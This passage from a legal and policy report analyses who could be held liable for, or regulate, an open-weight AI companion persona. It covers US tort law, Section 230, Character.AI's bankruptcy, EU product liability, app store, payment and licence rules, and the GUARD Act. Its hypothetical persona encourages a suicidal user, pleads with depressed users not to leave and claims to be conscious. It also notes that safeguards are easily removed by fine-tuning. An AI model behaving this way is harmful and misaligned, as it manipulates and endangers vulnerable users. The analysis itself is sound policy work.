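The company behind a hosted app is the natural defendant, because it controls the whole running system. An injured user would have to show that a reasonable safeguard was missing and would probably have prevented the injury. If the company had broken a state law requiring crisis referrals, many courts would treat the violation as evidence of negligence, or as negligence in itself.

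The character file's author has much better defences. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The same reasoning almost certainly protects Mira's card from strict liability. In negligence, the man would have to prove that the author should have foreseen the injury, and that the card caused it rather than the model or a later edit. The free speech defence is also strongest here, though it would be much weaker if the card told Mira to encourage suicide. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another appeals court let a suit proceed against a publisher that had conceded it meant its manual to help contract killers.

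A fine-tuner supplies a component, so the man would have to show that the weights were defective or that she helped to build them into the app. Open weights make a defect easier to prove, because his expert can download both the original model and Mira and give them the same conversation. Suppose that, in 1,000 attempts each, the original fails to refer him to help 50 times and Mira fails 800 times. About 750 of Mira's 800 failures, or 94%, would then be due to the fine-tuning. Civil cases require proof only that something is more likely than not, so this would be strong evidence that the fine-tuning caused the missing referral. He would still have to prove that a referral would have prevented the injury.

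Volunteers who write a chat front end are more like suppliers of a component that has no defect, since users choose the model themselves. To win against them, a plaintiff would need to show a fault in the program itself, such as a default instruction that tells every model to ignore signs of distress.

A company that sells hosted inference is in a stronger legal position than the app, because it may know nothing about Mira. A plaintiff could try the theory that survived against Google, but would have to prove that the host knew what Mira was doing and gave substantial help. The host is much more exposed to liability if it keeps running her after receiving a detailed complaint about her.

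That leaves the model developer, often the only party with money. The man would have to argue that the model was defective when the developer released it, because publishing weights for anyone to download does not count as participating in Mira's design. The developer would reply that someone else had altered the model. The man could answer that the alteration was foreseeable, since hobbyists routinely remove safeguards, and that a manufacturer must allow for foreseeable misuse.

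The plaintiff's difficulty is naming a safer design. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. If no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, the only alternative may be not to release the weights, and courts are reluctant to call a whole category of product defective. The plaintiff's argument works better against a developer that released a model with no safeguards when it could easily have trained some in.

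Character.AI cut costs partly by training open-weight models further instead of building its own, according to its chief executive's court declaration, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A future plaintiff could sue the developers of those models, but could not point to most of the facts that connected Google to Character.AI.

### Section 230 and sites that share characters

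Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". A person defamed in a forum post can therefore usually sue the poster but not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the site is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

A site that only offers Mira's card for download has a strong defence, because a user wrote the whole card. That user can't use this defence, since the card is her own content. It is less clear whether a site that also runs the chat can use it.

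Such a site would argue that it provides a neutral tool, because the author supplied Mira's personality, the user supplied the messages, and the model merely combined them. The site could add that it can't vet hundreds of thousands of characters, and that Congress passed Section 230 so that sites could host other people's material without vetting it all.

But the site's model, not a third party, wrote the reply that told a suicidal man he and Mira could be together, so the site seems to have created the content at least in part. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI. A federal appeals court held in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) that a site loses protection for material it helps to develop, and choosing the model that writes every sentence contributes more than that site's questionnaires did.

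This second argument is better for most of what Mira says, but if the site displays the greeting from her card word for word, that line is still the author's. A plaintiff can also avoid the dispute by suing over design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and, they said, encouraged reckless driving. The court let them proceed because their claim did not depend on anything another user had published. A plaintiff could sue over missing age checks or crisis referrals in the same way.

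Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* case, so her ruling doesn't settle whether Section 230 applies.

### When the defendant runs out of money

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The company partly blamed legal costs, but *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without them.

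Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the company. People with injury claims are grouped with the other unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If $10 million is left for unsecured creditors who are owed $100 million, a family with a $5 million claim would receive $500,000.

The claimants usually can't pursue the buyer for the rest. In the court notice it published in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks for a sale "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law permits. The claimants can still pursue other defendants, whom the pause does not normally protect. The law firm Gibbs Mura describes a suit filed in California two months before the bankruptcy against the company, both founders and Google. Mira's founders are unlikely to have a co-defendant with Google's resources.

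Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale must address safety and privacy. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says their notice reserved the states' right to object later. They wanted a buyer to check ages by more than a stated birthdate, restrict minors' open-ended chats, maintain crisis safeguards and let users delete their data before the sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Several states had been investigating the company since 2024 and had failed to agree terms with it, but only Kentucky's attorney general had sued.

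The states' requests had little effect at first. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's 48-page draft contract left out all nine of the states' conditions. In November a slightly larger coalition formally objected to the sale of chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

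On December 2 Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC the winning bidder for the platform at just over $32 million, and Disney the buyer of a $20 million licence to some of its technology. The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the new owner. That meets part of the states' objection, but they had also warned that the company probably recorded many minors as adults, and those accounts would still transfer. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, so neither is final.

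The attorneys general have some influence because the company needs a judge's approval to sell its assets. The judge also made the company name the investment firm behind Smirks and Pangs, as Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The buyer of OpenCharacter, the London platform, needed no such approval and remains undisclosed. A two-person company can switch off its server without holding an auction at which the states could object.

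### Why lawsuits rarely work against small developers

Lawyers for injured people in the United States usually take a share of the compensation, often a third, and are paid nothing if they lose. Suppose the man has a $3 million claim against Mira's founders and a 50% chance of winning, but their company owns only $10,000. The expected recovery is $5,000, of which the lawyer would get about $1,700, far less than one expert witness would cost. Even if the man were certain to win, the lawyer would get only about $3,300.

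Insurance could change this, but a company earning $500 a month may have none. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from business liability policies. A hobbyist may be better covered, because home insurance sometimes pays for injuries the policyholder carelessly causes outside any business.

Forming a company protects its owners' savings from the company's debts, but they are still liable for their own negligence. If one founder personally removed the crisis check, the man can sue her. She might then declare personal bankruptcy, which can cancel a debt for negligence but not one for wilful and malicious injury.

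If Mira's author is known only by a username, the man can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order the sharing site to identify the author. Courts often want evidence of a good claim before they order this, because people have a right to speak anonymously. The site may have only a disposable email address, and the time limit for suing, often two or three years, may run out while he searches.

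Suing a developer abroad is slower still. An American court can hear a case against a foreign developer only if the developer has enough connection with the state, such as by selling subscriptions there. If Noé Campo lost such a case over Seewa AI and had no property in the United States, the plaintiff would have to ask a French court to enforce the judgment.

Missing conversations are a harder problem for a harmed user than a missing address for the defendant. Garcia could quote her son's chats, but a host that deletes messages immediately has nothing to hand over. A front end usually keeps the only copy on the user's computer, where he may have edited or deleted it. Even with the full text, he would have to establish which model wrote it, since he might have switched between three in a week. An expert's comparison of two models would not help if he had used neither of them.

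### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 removes some of these obstacles for people in Europe. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product, whether users download it or reach it online. Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so a user could claim for diagnosed depression but not for merely being upset.

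Seewa AI has been online since March, so the older rules may still apply to it. But under the directive, a company that substantially modifies its product after the deadline can be liable as if it had placed a new product on the market. If Campo replaced Seewa's model with one that had no safeguards, his customers would have a good argument that he had substantially modified it.

The directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore doesn't cover a student who shares Mira's weights under an open licence and earns nothing from them. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A free version of Mira that collects chats for advertising would lose the exclusion.

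A company that builds free software into a paid product becomes liable for the software's defects. Suppose the founders download the student's weights and use them in their $12.49-a-month app. If the weights are defective and a customer is injured, the founders must pay, even though the student created the defect, and the customer has no claim against her under the directive. This is sensible because the founders earn the money and can test the model before they sell access to it. However, it also makes even a tiny company liable for defects in any free software it uses in its product.

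| Person in Mira's chain | Position under the new directive |
|---|---|
| Author of the character file | Outside; the directive does not treat information as a product |
| Fine-tuner who shares weights as a hobby | Outside if the software is free and open-source |
| Fine-tuner who sells the weights | Liable if they are defective |
| Volunteers behind a front end | Outside on the same terms as the hobbyist |
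| Company running a hosted app | Liable, including for free components it built in |
| Commercial model developer | Arguable; depends on the licence, the business purpose and where the defect arose |

The exclusion for open-source software supplied non-commercially may not protect the model developer. A large company may give weights away to promote its paid services, which looks commercial, or may attach a licence too restrictive to count as open-source. Even if the exclusion does not apply, a component maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product. The model developer could argue this if Mira's makers had told her never to break character.

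Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they must presume that the product was defective. That helps against a company that is hiding its logs but probably not against one that never kept any. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

Each member state must write these rules into its own law by December 9, and claimants will rely on that national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person cannot sue a private company under the directive alone. The country's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that does not provide a claim, the injured person might have to sue the state for the delay.

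Gomes observes that liability gives commercial actors an incentive to be careful but leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed. The directive's open-source exclusion has that effect. The directive also does not require software companies to carry insurance, so a European with a valid claim against Seewa AI might still collect very little. Member states may compensate people through public schemes when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable, but they are not required to create such schemes.

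## Private rules of app stores, model hosts, payment firms and licences

An app store could remove Mira's app within a day without having to prove that Mira had harmed anyone, whereas a lawsuit against her founders could take years and recover almost nothing. The companies that store the model's weights, run the model or process subscriptions can also refuse to serve the founders under their own rules.

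The rules of app stores, model hosts, payment firms and licences mostly concern sexual content, fraud and illegal material. Of the companies that makers of open-weight personas commonly depend on, only Apple clearly mentions romance with a virtual character in its rules. None of them appears to have a rule about chatbots claiming to be conscious.

### Apple's App Store

Since November 16, 2026, Apple has asked developers in its age rating questionnaire whether their app includes a "virtual companion that engages a user in sexual or romantic content". Apps that do are rated at least 18+. Developers must answer for every app by January 12, 2027, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*.

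Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* describes such a companion as a "persistent character, avatar, or conversational companion" whose lines may be "scripted or generated". Mira therefore falls under the rule once she tells users she loves them, whether the words come from her card or from the model. Unlike in Oregon, it does not matter whether she remembers users or asks unprompted questions. But the rating works through parental controls, so it does little for a fifteen-year-old whose parents have never switched them on. Apple also relies on developers to answer the questionnaire honestly.

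In an iPhone app, Mira can flirt but can't be sexually explicit. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* ban "explicit descriptions or displays of sexual organs or activities" meant to arouse, which covers text as well as pictures. Apple allows "erotic or sensual dialog" but requires an 18+ rating if it is frequent. The founders would have to keep an open-weight role-play model within these limits in every love scene.

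Under Apple's guidelines, an app's subtitle in the store must not "make unverifiable product claims", but Apple has no rule on what a character says about her own mind. A subtitle calling Mira "the first conscious AI girlfriend" would break the subtitle rule, and Apple could reject it without deciding whether she is conscious or what buyers believe.

The guidelines also make developers responsible for any chatbot they offer that runs outside the app's own code, as Mira does. Developers must filter objectionable material, let users report it and respond to reports promptly. They also need the user's consent to send promotional push notifications, a rule that could cover a message like Seewa AI's "I miss you" if it appeared on a phone's lock screen.

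Apple's staff review each app before release, and developers must give them a working account. But Mira's model runs on a server, so her founders could replace it the day after approval without submitting an update. In autumn 2026 Apple added a guideline against apps that misrepresent themselves during review and then change. Replacing Mira's model with a better one is probably acceptable, but replacing it with an uncensored one to add explicit scenes is not.

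Apple can remove an app that breaks its rules and close the developer's account. For content that users create, such as characters on a sharing app, Apple usually starts with a warning. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes the procedure Apple added in June. Apple asks the developer to delete the content and submit a plan to improve, and it may remove the app until the developer shows improvement. Serious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal.

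A one-person company may be more likely to be rejected because its app is too similar to others. Under the June update, Apple will also not accept new dating, flashlight or wallpaper apps, among others, unless they differ meaningfully from existing ones. AI companions are not on the list, but the list only gives examples, so the rule could cover an app like Seewa AI, which resembles many others.

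Developers who dislike these rules can offer Mira as a website, which Apple does not review. They can also distribute an iPhone app through other marketplaces in the EU and Japan, or through their own site in the EU. Apple still checks those apps, but its ban on explicit sexual material does not apply to them. Someone who builds Mira only for their own phone can install the app with Apple's free developer tools.

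### Google Play

Google's rules address many of the same topics but do not mention romance. The *AI-Generated Content* policy applies to apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature. Developers must prevent content that exploits children or enables deception, and users must be able to report a reply without leaving the app. A separate policy bars apps meant to be sexually gratifying.

Google and Apple differ most clearly on age. Google's *Preview* (2026) of its age-restriction policy lists four kinds of app that must block minors: real-money gambling, dating or matchmaking, random chat and anonymous chat. An AI girlfriend app arguably falls outside the dating category, because matchmaking normally involves a second person. Mira could therefore carry an 18+ rating on an iPhone while Google's list did not require her founders to block minors on Android.

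Google keeps testing AI apps after it approves them. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), a Google executive describes repeated checks on thousands of apps. Reviewers must be able to use paid features, and developers should keep records of the harmful prompts they have tested. He also warns developers not to rely only on a model's own filters. This is good advice for anyone using an open-weight model, since someone may have removed its safeguards. Apps that Google suspends for harmful content lose access to its advertising and payments.

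These checks look for sexual images of real people made without their consent. They would do little to catch a version of Mira that only writes text and pleads with users not to leave. Android users can install apps from outside Google Play, so Mira's founders could leave it more easily than they could leave Apple's store.

### Removals from the stores

Few removals of companion apps are well documented. Talkie, one of the apps in the farewell study, disappeared from Apple's US store in December 2024, and the only public explanation was unspecified technical reasons. MacRumors reports that Apple threatened to remove Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and links the threat to the rule on user-generated content.

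Apple and Google removed OmeTV, an app that connects strangers at random, after Australia's regulator contacted them about their duties under its code for app stores (eSafety, 2026). This is the best-documented removal, though OmeTV is not an AI companion. A regulator could also contact the stores about a companion app whose developer it could not find. There is no clear case of either store removing an app because its character claimed to love the user or to be conscious.

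### Hugging Face and other hosts

Mira's fine-tuned weights would probably be on Hugging Face, whose content policy stresses consent. It restricts sexual content "created without explicit consent" and any involving minors, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Mira is an invented adult, so her maker needs nobody's consent. The policy also bans "intentionally deceptive Content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, but its examples include phishing and disinformation, which bear little resemblance to a fictional character's claim to be conscious. Hugging Face could still act against her, because it reserves the right to moderate other content if developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*.

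Much of the checking depends on users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository, the folder that holds a model's files, opens a public discussion, so Mira's maker can see any complaint made about her this way. Hugging Face can delete the files or suspend the account. An uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

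Good evidence shows that Hugging Face changed its terms after contact with Australia's regulator, eSafety. The regulator announced the change in a statement on services that turn photographs into fake nudes. Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued enforcement action against technology company* dates this enforcement action to November 27, 2025. Under the archived policy, uploaders must now "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. eSafety expects Hugging Face to enforce the terms if it learns of a breach, and the company may face penalties if it doesn't.

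Whether Hugging Face enforces its policy well is less clear. In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without users having to bypass safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter on July 30 asking the company what it would do about such tools. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy forbids. If the site misses models whose file names show a clear violation, it is unlikely to look closely at a text model whose persona pleads with users.

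GitHub, where SillyTavern's developers publish their code, bans pornographic material, including graphic text. An explicit character card could break that rule, but a chat program that only loads cards should not. GitHub can delete a project or suspend an account, but anyone who has copied the project usually has its full history, so volunteers can put it on another code host the same day.

Some hobbyists run personas as bots on Discord, a chat service made up of communities called servers. Discord limits adult content to age-restricted spaces and requires developers to verify their identity before a bot can join more than 100 servers. Developers also need Discord's permission to train AI models on users' messages, so Mira's makers could not fine-tune her on her Discord chats without it. If Discord disables the bot, they can move Mira to another chat service or their own website.

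Companies that sell hosted inference set their own terms, and a developer who uses a router such as OpenRouter is also bound by the terms of whichever company runs the model. All ban illegal content, but they differ on adult role play. At least some tolerate it, since some of the role play on OpenRouter includes adult content.

An explicit ban on simulated romance might not work better. When OpenAI opened its store for custom chatbots in January 2024, it banned those "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but reporters found AI girlfriends there within days.

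### Payment firms and the Civitai case

When a user pays for Mira by card, the payment passes through a processor such as Stripe, the merchant's bank, and a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The networks set rules for the banks, which pass them on to processors and merchants, often in a stricter form. A network can fine a bank that handles forbidden sales, so the bank has good reason to drop a questionable merchant that brings in $500 a month.

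Mastercard's 2021 standards for adult sites require the merchant to verify the age and identity of everyone shown, obtain their consent, and review material before publishing it. These rules make sense for filmed pornography but are a poor fit for a love scene that a language model writes for one reader, because it has no performers and nobody could review it in advance. Many processors avoid the question by refusing adult businesses altogether.

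The clearest case of payment pressure on an open-model community involves Civitai, a site where people share AI models, mostly for images. It had 23.2 million monthly visits by April 2024, according to LA Weekly. Payment processors had good reason to worry about the site. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* notes that the outlet had repeatedly reported on people using Civitai to make sexual images of real people without consent.

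According to Civitai (2025), payment processors told the site in January 2025 to remove all adult content or lose card payments. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site that spring banned content showing incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and stopped creators earning money from the likenesses of real people. Civitai still lost card payments. Its notice *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) told users that cards would stop working that Friday, but the processor withdrew a day early without warning.

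The number of people buying Civitai's virtual currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. On October 13 the company relaunched a separate site without adult content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. The original site kept its adult content and used other payment methods. Sogni, a competitor, says in its marketing page *The creator-first Civitai alternative* that since April 2026 the adult content has been on another site that accepts only cryptocurrency.

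Civitai's payment processors made the content harder to pay for but did not remove it. 404 Media found that volunteers had copied some of Civitai's deleted models to Hugging Face and built an index where anyone could look up a deleted model by its name, old link or digital fingerprint. In July 2025 a rival, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

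If Mira's hosted app lost the same share of its $500 monthly revenue, the founders would still have about $235. That would probably cover inference costs, so the app could survive, although the founders might decide it was no longer worth their time. Losing a processor can also cause lasting trouble, since Mastercard runs a shared list of merchants that banks have dropped for cause, and a name stays on it for five years. None of this affects a student who gives away Mira's card for free.

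| Private body | What it bans or requires | Rule on simulated relationships | Rule on claims to be conscious | Who checks | Sanction | Where Mira could go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | No explicit sexual text; filters and a way to report | Yes, a rating of 18+ for romance | None, apart from unverifiable claims in subtitles | Apple's reviewers | Removal; closed account | A website; other marketplaces in the EU and Japan |
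| Google Play | No sexually gratifying apps; reporting inside the app | None | None | Google, before and after release | Removal; loss of ads and payments | A website; direct installation |
| Hugging Face | No sexual content involving minors or lacking consent | None | None | Users and staff | Deletion; suspended account | Another repository; file sharing |
| GitHub | No pornographic material, including graphic text | None | None | Users and staff | Deletion; suspended account | Another code host |
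| Discord | Adult content only in restricted spaces; verified developers for large bots | None | None | Users and staff | Disabled bot or account | Another chat service |
| Inference hosts | No illegal content; adult rules vary | Varies | None found | The host | Cancelled key | Another host; a home computer |
| Card networks and processors | Identity and consent checks; many processors refuse adult content | None | None | Banks and processors | Loss of card payments | Specialist processors; cryptocurrency |

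### What model licences require

A licence accompanies the weights wherever they go, so in principle it binds even people whom no platform monitors. In practice, many licences place almost no limits on use. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard open-source licences, let people use a model for any purpose if they keep the legal notices. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, and found 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, together 57%. Only 106 of the 500 had a use policy in their documentation or licence.

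The terms that do limit use differ on what a persona maker must disclose. Examples include Meta's policy for Llama 4, Google's 2024 policy for its Gemma models and the OpenRAIL-M licence from the research project BigScience.

| Terms | Disclosure that text comes from an AI | Romantic or sexual personas |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 and MIT | None | No limit |
| Llama 4 policy | No presenting output as human-made; users must learn of known dangers | Lawful adult romance allowed, with any age checks the law requires |
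| Gemma policy (2024) | No claiming, in order to deceive, that a human made the content | No sexual chatbots, with an exception for artistic purposes |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | A clear statement that a machine generated the content | No exploiting vulnerable groups in ways likely to cause harm |

Mira can say "I'm an AI, and I'm conscious" under all of these terms. If she insisted to a sincere user that she was a real woman, her makers would probably breach the Llama policy. That policy also forbids developers to skip age checks that the law requires for obscene material, which makes some state laws part of the contract. Llama 4's terms do not permit companies based in the EU to build on its models, so Noé Campo could not lawfully use them for Seewa AI in Paris.

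Publishing a use policy does not make it binding. The Chinese company Alibaba has a usage policy on its website, but it releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and the models' documentation does not mention the policy. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 does not allow for such limits, because it grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing the work on. US courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that were merely available through a link. A hobbyist who builds Mira on a downloaded Qwen model has probably never agreed to Alibaba's policy.

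Even a carefully drafted licence may have a weak legal basis. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which requires a human author, but a training process produces a model's weights. If a court held that nobody owns copyright in the weights, the licensor would have to rely on contract. A contract binds only people who accepted it, and someone who got the weights from a friend may never have accepted the licence.

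A model can also carry the licence terms of the models it was built from. DeepSeek made smaller models by training other companies' models on the output of its own, and released them under the MIT licence, but the original models' licences still apply. If Mira's maker starts from one based on Llama, she has to follow Meta's policy even though the download page lists MIT. For a merged model, she would have to check the licence of every model that went into it.

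There is no public case of a licensor enforcing a use policy against someone who made an AI persona. The nearest example again involves Civitai. Stability AI, which develops the Stable Diffusion image models, banned sexually explicit output from July 31, 2025. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would stop offering Stability AI's core models in its image generator from July 30.

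Civitai had a business to protect, and because it ran the generator itself, it could comply by switching those models off. It could not disable the copies on people's own computers. Because licensors can rarely enforce their terms against hobbyists, Chae and colleagues suggest relying partly on repositories, which could delist models with a record of misuse and ask people to acknowledge safety information before downloading.

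### Speed and reach against fair procedure

Private rules can take effect much faster than statutes. Civitai tightened its content rules within about four months of the processors' ultimatum, while most of the state companion laws have yet to take effect. Private rules are also easy to enforce across borders. Apple can require an 18+ rating from a developer in Paris or Ohio, and it doesn't need a French court to enforce the decision. A company too small to be worth suing may face no penalty other than losing its app store listing.

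But the companies can act with little explanation. 404 Media reported that Stripe cut off WishTender, a gift-list service popular with sex workers that bans nudity and adult words. It had earlier reported that Stripe was handling payments for Civitai and another site used for AI pornography. Stripe's written policy prohibits adult content, yet those two riskier sites kept their payment service. Apple publishes its rules and lets developers appeal, but its guidelines warn against apps that are "just plain creepy". Mira's founders could not reliably predict whether a reviewer would find her creepy.

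Pressure from payment firms can make lawful fiction disappear along with abusive material. In July 2025 Itch.io, a site where independent developers sell games, removed adult games from its search results under such pressure. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* quotes a critic who said "we're really hamstringing the future of arts and communication". Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required restrictions on such sites. A developer whose work disappeared might never learn whether a card network, a bank or a payment processor had made the decision. She also could not rely on the First Amendment, because it restrains governments, not private companies.

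Supporters of the payment firms can fairly reply that no company should have to profit from material it finds abhorrent, and that Civitai did little about some serious abuse until its income was at risk. This is a good argument for acting against sexual images of real people, but a much weaker one for acting against a text romance between an adult and an invented character, since no other real person appears in it.

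Most of these rules also target the wrong part of Mira's behaviour. Her founders could lose card payments if she writes an explicit scene at an adult's request, but keep them if she begs a depressed user to stay. Apple's 18+ rating comes closest to addressing emotional dependence, but it protects only minors. If payment firms push adult personas onto sites that accept only cryptocurrency, the personas' users also lose an app store's reviewers and age ratings.

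Private rules seem most defensible when a law sets their aim and developers can challenge decisions made under them. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove a user's content. If Hugging Face deleted Mira's weights, a developer in Paris could demand an explanation under that act, but the act gives her no such right against a payment processor that stops handling her subscriptions.

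## Where open weights leave gaps and how they might be closed

Hugging Face can delete Mira's weights from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them. Every other tool for controlling her also has limits. The table assumes that the card's author and the fine-tuner are unpaid hobbyists who share their work as free downloads, and that volunteers write the front end. The hosted app sells subscriptions through a website and an app store, and rents its model from an inference host. "Reaches" means that someone could use the tool against whoever is responsible for that form of Mira.

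| Legal or private tool | Character file | Fine-tuned model | Chat front end | Hosted app | Private local use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State companion laws | Does not reach | Arguable | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
| State rules on claims to be sentient (minors only) | Does not reach | Arguable | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
| US and EU consumer protection law | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Reaches | Does not reach |
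| US injury lawsuits | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
| EU AI Act notice | Does not reach | Does not reach | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
| EU data protection law | Does not reach | Arguable | Does not reach | Reaches | Does not reach |
| EU product liability | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Reaches | Does not reach |
| China's draft rules | Does not reach | Does not reach | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
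| Australia's codes and standard | Does not reach | Arguable | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
| App stores | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Reaches | Does not reach |
| Repositories and code hosts | Reaches | Reaches | Reaches | Does not reach | Does not reach |
| Inference hosts | Does not reach | Arguable | Arguable | Reaches | Does not reach |
| Payment firms | Does not reach | Does not reach | Does not reach | Reaches | Does not reach |
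| Model licence | Does not reach | Arguable | Does not reach | Arguable | Arguable |

Twelve of the fourteen tools apply to the hosted app. Only the licence applies to private local use, and a licensor can't see what happens on a stranger's computer. Even when a tool does apply to Mira, it may go unused. Attorneys general have bigger targets, and Hugging Face has no rule against a persona that begs users to stay.

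### How the gaps arise

A company that runs a closed model can correct it for every user at once. The maker of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, which, as Tse and colleagues point out, works only if people adopt it. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded Mira's weights when her maker discovers that she sometimes agrees with users who say they want to die. The maker posts a corrected file, and 6,000 of them install it. The other 4,000 keep the old version, and the maker doesn't know who they are. Nobody could carry out a recall, even if a court ordered one. People can also remove the safeguards that developers train into open weights, though Gomes notes that closed models have the same weakness when their providers offer fine-tuning.

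Crisis referrals, age estimates and annual counts all depend on an operator whose software reads the messages, so they don't work on a private computer, where only the user sees the conversation. The lack of monitoring also gives someone running a Mira at home more privacy than Seewa AI's customers, because Noé Campo can read what those customers confess to their companions.

Most duties under American law fall on an operator, but Mira can run without one. A fifteen-year-old could download a front end, Mira's character card and a small model in an evening and connect them herself. She would be both the closest thing to an operator and the child the law is meant to protect. Nobody else would know her age or be able to change what Mira says to her.

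The parts may also come from five makers in five countries. Suppose a company in Hangzhou trained the model, a student in Warsaw fine-tuned it, an author in São Paulo wrote the card, a volunteer in Berlin maintains the front end, and a firm in Singapore runs the model for a user in Ohio. If Mira harms that user, Ohio's attorney general has five parties to investigate under five legal systems. Each can truthfully reply that the harmful words depended on someone else's part. Tse and colleagues treat it as an open question who is responsible when people modify a released model for harmful purposes.

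### Gaps that closed models share

Several of these problems would remain if the same persona ran on a closed model, so open weights don't cause them. Campo would still live in Paris and take in about $100 a month, so an American lawyer would have little reason to sue him. OpenCharacter's buyer would still be undisclosed. The card's author would still be identified only by a username on a sharing site, since a card works equally well with a closed model.

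The main difference is that the provider of a hosted model can monitor traffic, cancel a developer's key or retire the model for everyone, which no provider can do once a model is running on a home computer. These powers help only if the provider looks for violations, and OpenAI's store filled with AI girlfriends within days of a ban on them.

Open weights directly cause two of the gaps: nobody can withdraw the model, and people can run it unobserved. They also worsen the problem of the missing operator, because a front end connected to a closed model at least has a provider behind it. The other gaps arise because developers are small, anonymous and based abroad. A complete ban on new open-weight releases would make Seewa AI no easier to regulate.

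### The GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* would bar everyone under 18 from using AI companions. Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in October 2025 with 19 co-sponsors from both parties, and the Judiciary Committee reported a rewritten version on May 11, 2026.

The committee's version covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, if it also meets one of two conditions. The first is that it shows persistent affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures. The second is that it has a persistent persona and "holds itself out as a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity". Mira meets both. If her founders deleted her claim to be conscious, the bill would still cover her because she would still be a fictional character, and a notice calling her fictional would only confirm this. The bill doesn't prohibit the claim itself,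 so Mira could keep telling adults that she is conscious as long as she never claimed to be human.

Mira's founders would have to require every user to have an account. They would have to freeze existing accounts until the holders proved they were adults, repeat the check periodically and turn minors away. They could verify age with an identity document, age information from a bank or phone account that rests on such a document, or another commercially reasonable method, but a typed birth date would not be enough. They would also have to disclose at the start of each conversation that Mira is an AI.

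The maximum penalty is $250,000 per violation, with no exemption for small developers. For an app that takes in $500 a month, that is nearly 42 years of revenue. A court could impose far less, but two people deciding whether to launch an app will think about the maximum.

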